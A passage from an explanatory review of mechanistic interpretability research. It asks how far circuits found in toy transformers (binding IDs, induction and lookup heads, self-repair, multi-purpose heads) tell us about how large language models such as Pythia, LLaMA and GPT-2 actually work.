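Swapping either set of IDs reversed the pairs, and swapping both restored them. When the researchers used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher. The result of swapping both, shown in the last column of the table, matters most. It is hard to explain as damage, because two damaging changes would be unlikely to cancel out, but it is expected if the model's answers depend only on whether the IDs match.

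In terms of the four jobs, the experiment finds the product of binding in the vectors at the names and countries. It also shows that addressing depends on a part of those vectors that researchers can change without changing the content. This matches role separation much more closely than similar recall accuracy would. But because the vectors are frozen, the experiment doesn't show how the model creates the IDs. It also doesn't identify the heads that write or match them, or test filtering.

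The lookup also seems to need an extra step. An induction head can match b directly to the mark for b, but a model with binding IDs must first use the name in the question to get the right ID, then use the ID to get the country.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes the IDs more concretely. It finds a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which names and attributes appear, and reports that this subspace is crucial to binding. For instance, in a text about what is in Box Z, Box M and Box H, the ID for Box M would amount to "second".

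The model could use order to assign the IDs and ignore position when it later looks something up. This would explain another of Feng and Steinhardt's results. When they changed the position information for the two names so that the names appeared to trade places, the answers hardly changed. The IDs were already in the vectors by then.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the mechanism became more reliable with size. IDs taken from one task also worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

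### Similar representations, different circuits

Small models can develop some of these representations too. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with the same settings as GPT-2 small on a task with two rules. The third token repeats the first in an ABA sequence and the second in an ABB sequence. The model sees one complete example made of arbitrary tokens, then two new tokens, and must supply the third.

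Pretrained language models solve a similar task with three kinds of attention head. The first kind identifies whether a token plays the role of A or B, the second continues the pattern of roles, and the third converts the required role back into a token. Li and Webb found the first kind in their own models. Three heads in an early layer attended from the third token of the example to the earlier token it repeated, and their outputs depended on the rule but very little on the specific tokens. The other two kinds were missing. Instead, the model kept the two new tokens in separate subspaces at the last position and, depending on the rule, rotated them so that the right one reached the output.

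The small models shared the first step with large language models but did the rest differently. Someone who had studied only the small models would have predicted the wrong heads for the second half of the task in the large ones.

To test whether the role representation affected the model's answers, the researchers subtracted the average vector for role A from the third token of an ABA example and added the average for role B. They counted how often the model switched to the answer given by the ABB rule. The model almost never switched with 200 training examples and always switched with 100,000. The rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, it was 5% for models trained on two rules and 95% for models trained on ten.

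High accuracy was not a reliable sign of this representation. When each token appeared in only one role during training, the models still did almost perfectly on new sequences of the same kind, but the switching rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. Soni and colleagues similarly found that models stopped passing the readout test when each register had its own symbols.

The architecture mattered much less. Models that used one matrix for queries, keys and values reached 100%, which supports the earlier conclusion that role separation doesn't require separate matrices. Even a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, showed the same signs of role representation. On a second task, binding names to attributes, Li and Webb found that more varied data also favoured binding IDs, and that multilayer perceptrons showed a sign of these too.

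The swapping experiments that find a binding ID in LLaMA show that the information is separate in the residual stream. If a network without heads can also develop a binding ID, this result is not evidence that different heads have different jobs. Finding out which parts of the network keep the information separate requires ablation or path patching.

### The same steps with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used path patching to follow one circuit through training. They studied Pythia models at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training, using the indirect-object task, in which the correct answer is the name that appears only once (Mary, if John appears twice).

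In the circuit they found, different heads handle addressing and content. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads towards Mary, and the name-mover heads copy her name to the end of the sentence. Copy-suppression heads lower John's score. Adhikari's two-head toy model also combined a head that raised the scores of names with one that mainly lowered the score of the wrong name, but it had no separate heads for steering.

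Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing ordered series, such as days of the week, lost that function just as a head in the last layer took it up. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall.

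Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At every checkpoint, they reselected the heads for each job and measured how much each step depended on them, dividing the effect of removing those heads' contribution by the effect of removing everything that could have influenced the same step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. It stayed stable after the circuit had formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

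Because the researchers looked for particular kinds of head, the scores measure how far the known algorithm persists. A model that scores 50% could also be using a second mechanism that none of their tests would detect. The circuits also differed between models. The one in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits in the larger models. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia on this task, but in GPT-2 they lower the score of the right name.

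Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. For each of four tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance. The number of parts in that circuit correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9, over a handful of model sizes. Larger models tended to keep the same parts in their circuits for longer, although some circuits changed considerably even late in training.

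All these models came from one family and were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can solve. This may favour agreement, since a larger model is less likely to use a different method when a simple one works. They think that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, may well show different trends.

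## What limits the step from a toy task to a language model?

Suppose a toy model solves "a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?" with one head that binds cues to answers and another that matches them. To conclude that a language model divides the work in the same way, we need four premises:

1. The language model faces the same demand.
2. It has the same parts available.
3. Training selects the same solution.
4. Other tasks that use the same parts do not change that solution.

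If one of these assumptions is false, the language model may still work like the toy model, but the toy model is no longer much evidence that it does. Researchers didn't need the argument from toy models for induction heads, because they found them in language models directly. The argument matters more for claims that are harder to check in language models, such as the claim that a head's keys leave out content.

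### Does text make the same demand?

A lookup task leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to the experimenter, but a language model may rely on some of it. Adhikari, for example, reduced sentences such as "When John and Mary met, John gave a book to" to three names and a marker. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that GPT-2 small relies on the word "and" in the full sentences.

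Earlier work had shown that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal encodes. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal vector into a few features. The features suggested that the signal records whether the name first appeared before or after "and". To test this, they took the two layers that contain induction heads and replaced their attention outputs at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. Changing every name, adding text at the start and adding text between the two mentions preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero gives 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

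Adhikari's sequences contain no "and", so a model trained on them can't learn this signal. An experimenter could add the word, but would first have to know that it matters, which researchers learned by studying the language model.

Toy models and language models can also succeed at different tasks. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained a separate four-layer transformer on each task in a set and gave most of those tasks to five pretrained language models. The language models received a description of the task and three solved examples, and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect answers 100%, and counted a task as solved if the best run or the best language model reached 90% on the largest inputs, of size 256 for the small transformers and 128 for the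 language models.

| Task | Small transformers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Return the item at a given position | Solved | Not solved |
| One step of induction | Solved | Not solved |
| Two steps of induction | Not solved | Not solved |
| Say which of two symbols is more common | Solved | Not solved |
| Say whether a graph contains a given edge | Not solved | Solved |

The language models had seen three examples of the one-step induction task, while the small transformers had seen up to 65,536. The language models also had to work out the task from a description. The set of symbols doesn't grow with the sequence, so each symbol occurs many times in a long sequence, and the model has to choose the right occurrence. These difficulties could make the task hard for language models even though they have induction heads, which compute exactly one step of induction. When Altabaa and colleagues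 allowed reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128.

These results show that accuracy on a toy task poorly predicts how well a language model will do when prompted with the same task. They are weaker evidence about role separation, because the researchers measured only accuracy. A language model could have a working lookup circuit and still fail because the prompt leads it to look up the wrong thing.

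### Data with a hidden hierarchy

If toy tasks demand too little, researchers can make the data more like text. In a document, the subject influences the topic of each paragraph, and both influence the choice of words. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, built artificial sequences with a similar structure. Each sequence has one hidden variable, like a document's subject, and each of its segments has another that depends on the first, like a paragraph's topic. Most tokens in a segment depend only on the segment's variable, but the last token depends on both. To predict that last token well, the model must combine information from several segments. A flat control has the same segments and similar token statistics but no variable for the whole sequence, so earlier segments don't help with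 the prediction.

Small transformers trained on the hierarchical data developed induction heads, function vectors and self-repair between heads (also called the Hydra effect), while all three stayed near zero in models trained on the flat data. Removing whole layers instead of single heads produced a weaker difference in self-repair, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

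The comparison was repeated with larger models. One learned from text in which each token depended only on the few before it, and it developed none of the three phenomena. Another learned from an artificial grammar with documents, sentences, subjects and verbs. It formed induction heads after about 6,000 steps, and its self-repair was stronger than that of OLMo-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text.

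Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is absolutely necessary for all three. That is too strong for induction heads, because Bietti and colleagues' models learned them from sequences whose only hidden structure was a set of pairings that changed with each sequence. The flat control also removes any benefit from attending to earlier segments, so another kind of long-range dependence might have produced the same heads.

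The self-repair result shows that a model doesn't have to be large or trained on real text to compensate for a missing head. This suggests that some differences between toy models and language models come from the data rather than from size. But the study did not vary size and data independently, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

### Does the language model have the same parts?

A language model has many more attention heads than a toy model, and a lookup can spread over a large share of them. The community that Wang found around the induction heads contained 30 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but 443 of 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B. Removing those 443 eliminated 97.1% of the gain from copying, while removing 443 of the other heads eliminated only 2.9%. Removing a third set of the same size, which happened to include 222 of the community's heads, eliminated 90.5%. We can't infer from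 a toy circuit with one head for binding and one for matching how 443 heads divide the work, or how many of them do something else.

How a model encodes position also affects which solutions it can learn. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 32 items, with nine position encodings and three model sizes. Only 5 of the 27 combinations could still do one-step induction on inputs of 256 items. Encodings based on relative distance worked for induction, but the best results on two other tasks came from a different encoding or from none. So a finding from a toy model may not hold in a language model that encodes position differently.

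Extra parts also make self-repair possible, so the same experiment can give a large effect in a toy model and a small one in a language model. Rohweder and colleagues review several explanations from 2023 and 2024. One involves copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word when earlier parts of the model have predicted it and it already occurs in the context. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a word's score and a suppression head responds by subtracting 1. If we remove the copying head, there is nothing left to suppress, so the score falls by only 2 and the ablation understates the copying head's contribution. Feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output can have a similar effect, and LayerNorm can amplify what remains, as in Zhang's experiments.

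*Start Making Sense(s)* removed six Pythia-410M heads that seemed to help with ambiguous words. The damage was clearest in the first 12 of the model's 24 layers. In the last layers, it was no greater than the damage from removing control heads, except at one early checkpoint. Later layers may have repaired the damage, or other heads may already have been supplying the same information.

Self-repair can be hard to recognise. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) removed a group of heads from Pythia 1B while it processed ordinary text. The right token's score fell sharply but the prediction loss barely changed, and the two measures differed by a factor of 25. The paper attributes this to later parts of the model reconstructing the prediction. However, the loss depends on how the right token's score compares with the others, so it would also stay the same if all the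 scores fell by the same amount.

Ablation can also make the wrong heads look important. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by the effect of removing them. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, were attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the query. The researchers had to exclude these to study heads that learn to attend to a particular token.

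Rohweder and colleagues' toy models also repair themselves, so researchers can study self-repair where they control the data. But the proposed explanation needs more work. The theorem covers heads that gather separate evidence for the same hidden variable, where each further piece of evidence adds less to the right token's score than the one before. According to the theorem, removing one of these heads leaves that score at least as high, on average. Diminishing returns don't guarantee this. For example, if the score were the square root of the total evidence, two heads with one unit each would give a score of 1.41, and removing one would lower it to 1.

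### Does training select the same solution?

A small transformer can learn two abilities separately but fail to learn them in combination. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, small transformers learned to retrieve an item from a given position and to tell whether a few fixed positions contained an odd or even number of 1s. But they failed when they had to retrieve two or three items and then tell whether those items included an odd or even number of 1s. Finding an edge in a graph was also too hard when training gave feedback only on the final answer, but became learnable with feedback on every edge. What a model learns therefore depends on how the task presents the problem, and a language model's training text mixes lookups with everything else.

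Random starting weights also affect which layer a head with a given role appears in. *Start Making Sense(s)* compared nine versions of Pythia-14M trained with different random seeds. The head that attended most to the word that settles an ambiguous noun's meaning was in layer 3 in about half of them and layer 4 in the rest.

The solution can also change during training. In the main version of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 linked nouns to the words that disambiguate them, such as "lamb" to "marinated". Rivière and Trott removed these heads and measured how closely the model's representations still matched human judgements of meaning. After 2,000 training steps, removing both heads reduced the match much more than removing either one. By the end of training, removing one particular head reduced it almost as much as removing both, so the other had become nearly irrelevant, a change they call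 "passing the baton".

The head that stayed important had the simpler attention pattern. In a phrase such as "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", the word just before the noun. The head that faded still attended to "friendly". Someone who examined only the finished model would miss the head that tracked the meaningful word more flexibly.

Language models can also add a step that changes the result of a lookup. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied Pythia models that first learn to copy a repeated name and later develop heads that suppress it. In the 160-million-parameter model, the share of one suppressing head's attention that went to the name's second mention rose from less than 1% at training step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. The head's direct effect on the name's score went from almost zero to −1.3 over the same period, and reached −6.2 by the end of training. The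 paper treats these measurements as descriptive because they don't show what the head caused. Even so, training on a toy task that always rewards copying would not favor such a head.

Even so, the underlying algorithm may be stable. Tigges and colleagues found that individual heads in Pythia changed roles while the steps of the indirect-object circuit stayed much the same. A claim about the steps can therefore remain true after changes that would make a claim about particular heads false.

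### What happens when heads have several jobs?

A head in a toy model can perform a single task, but Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform two or more unrelated tasks. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features most strongly associated with it. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads.

This estimate is rough because it relies on human judgement, and the researchers note that they may have missed a common theme in some heads. They used ablation to confirm the finding for one head, in layer 10. This head copies digits, as in a caption that reads "Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/8", and also helps complete the random-looking characters at the end of web links. Removing it raised the loss on both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

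Newer models also contain heads with several uses. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found "general-purpose" heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Altering where these heads attended improved translation for more than one language pair and more than one kind of grammatical problem. This shows what the heads can help with when altered, which may differ from what they normally do. The examples also don't include a percentage to compare with the 90% for GPT-2.

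*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) found that fewer than 7% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an importance score above a low threshold across eight functions, such as retrieval, calculation and logical reasoning. This doesn't show that each head has a separate role, because a function can depend on a small group of heads that also serve other functions.

A head with several jobs can still keep addressing separate from content, because its keys can hold the information for each job along a separate direction. But if those directions overlap, information for one job can change the attention scores for another, as the leaked digit does in the worked lookup example. A toy model trained only on lookups would never show this interference between jobs.

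Heads can also look like duplicates because a toy task doesn't test how they differ. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. When only one token of the cue repeated, one head gave about 70% of its attention to the right position and the other gave less than 30%. When two or more tokens repeated, the second head also rose above 70%. They then edited real text with longer repeats so that only one token matched. The second head's attention to the right position fell from 55% to 5%, while the first head still gave it 43%. In the toy task "a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?", every cue is a single token, so the second head would look like a weak copy of the first instead of a specialist in longer cues.

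### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

A description of a head that is accurate on one kind of input can be wrong on another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to close nested brackets of 20 types. The second layer selects the right closing bracket by looking up the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

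The researchers simplified this head by keeping only the main directions in its queries and keys. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so it made the original look worse at generalising than it was. Another simplification, which placed all the attention on the highest-scoring position, matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training. It did slightly better than the original on those, and so made the original look better at generalising than it was.

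Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on other programming languages. They suggest that the gaps may be larger on algorithmic tasks, where a model has to use a particular feature precisely. Lookups are such tasks.

A clear account of the keys and queries in a toy model may not predict even how that model will handle sequences unlike its training data. Researchers can check this before they turn to a language model by testing the account on such sequences.

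### Which claims might transfer?

A claim about a circuit can hold in another model in some respects and fail in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which two models may correspond. Here they are applied to the lookup circuit:

| Axis | Example of a claim | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
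| Function | Some head matches a cue and copies what followed it | Strong for induction heads |
| Development | Heads that attend to the previous token form at about the same point in training | Strong within the Pythia family |
| Position | These heads are in a particular layer | Weak, since the layer varies with the seed |
| Relations | A previous-token head supplies the keys of the induction heads | Good in GPT-2 small, from Wang's map |
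| Configuration | The heads occupy a particular region of the space of possible weights | Not tested in Trott's study |

Trott studied previous-token heads, which could do the binding in a lookup, to see when they develop and where they are in the model. The study used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on English stories and measured the average share of each head's attention that went from a token to the one just before it.

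Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. Across the 16 checkpoints, the curves for the strongest head's attention had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Correlations this high are easier to get when every curve rises steeply once, but they show that the rises happened at nearly the same time. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

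The location of these heads was less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

All these models learned from the same data, so the timing may not carry over to other model families, and is even less likely to carry over to a toy model, where a training step means something quite different. Trott also identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to predictions, so heads that develop similarly in two models could still have different functions. Trott argues that shared function is probably the only strict requirement for calling two circuits the same, and that agreement on the other axes adds confidence.

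For role separation, the most promising claims to transfer from a toy task to a language model are about what heads do and how they relate to each other. For example, the claim that one head writes the mark that another head's keys read doesn't depend on the number of layers or heads, and path patching can test it in both toy and language models. The claim that the first layer binds and the second matches describes a two-layer model, so it can transfer only as a claim that binding comes before matching.

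### The dispute over toy models

Researchers disagree about how much these limits count against toy models. The usual alternative is to study a language model on a narrow set of prompts, such as indirect-object sentences, but defenders of toy models argue that this can also mislead. Language models seem to make heavy use of superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap. A circuit that looks clean on one kind of prompt may overlap with others active only on different text. A toy model often has enough room to keep its features apart, and researchers can examine it on the full range of its training data. Their account of the toy model is then more likely to be right, though they clearly still have to show that it applies to a language model.

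Critics say that many researchers develop an elegant hypothesis in a toy model and never check whether a real language model works that way. Real models are messy, and in the critics' view, a method that avoids the mess can miss what we want to understand.

Each side has evidence. The layer-10 head in GPT-2 supports the worry about narrow prompts, because testing it only on captions would not reveal its role in web links. The signal based on "and" supports the critics, because the toy version of the task had removed it. Friedman and colleagues' simplified accounts failed within a two-layer model, which counts against assuming that toy models are easy to understand. Toy models can also differ from one another, as Sagitova and colleagues noted about surplus heads.

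Some defenders of toy models add that features found in toy models but not in current language models may appear in more advanced language models. This is possible, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any toy result, so it needs a reason to expect the particular feature.

If software could automatically find the circuits in every new language model, there would be less need to infer them from toy models. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, and in what respects, to make sense of the results. Toy models with a known circuit would also remain useful for testing the software. For now, exhaustive tests of large models are expensive, and researchers can use a toy model to choose which connection to test first, even if the test then shows that the language model works differently.
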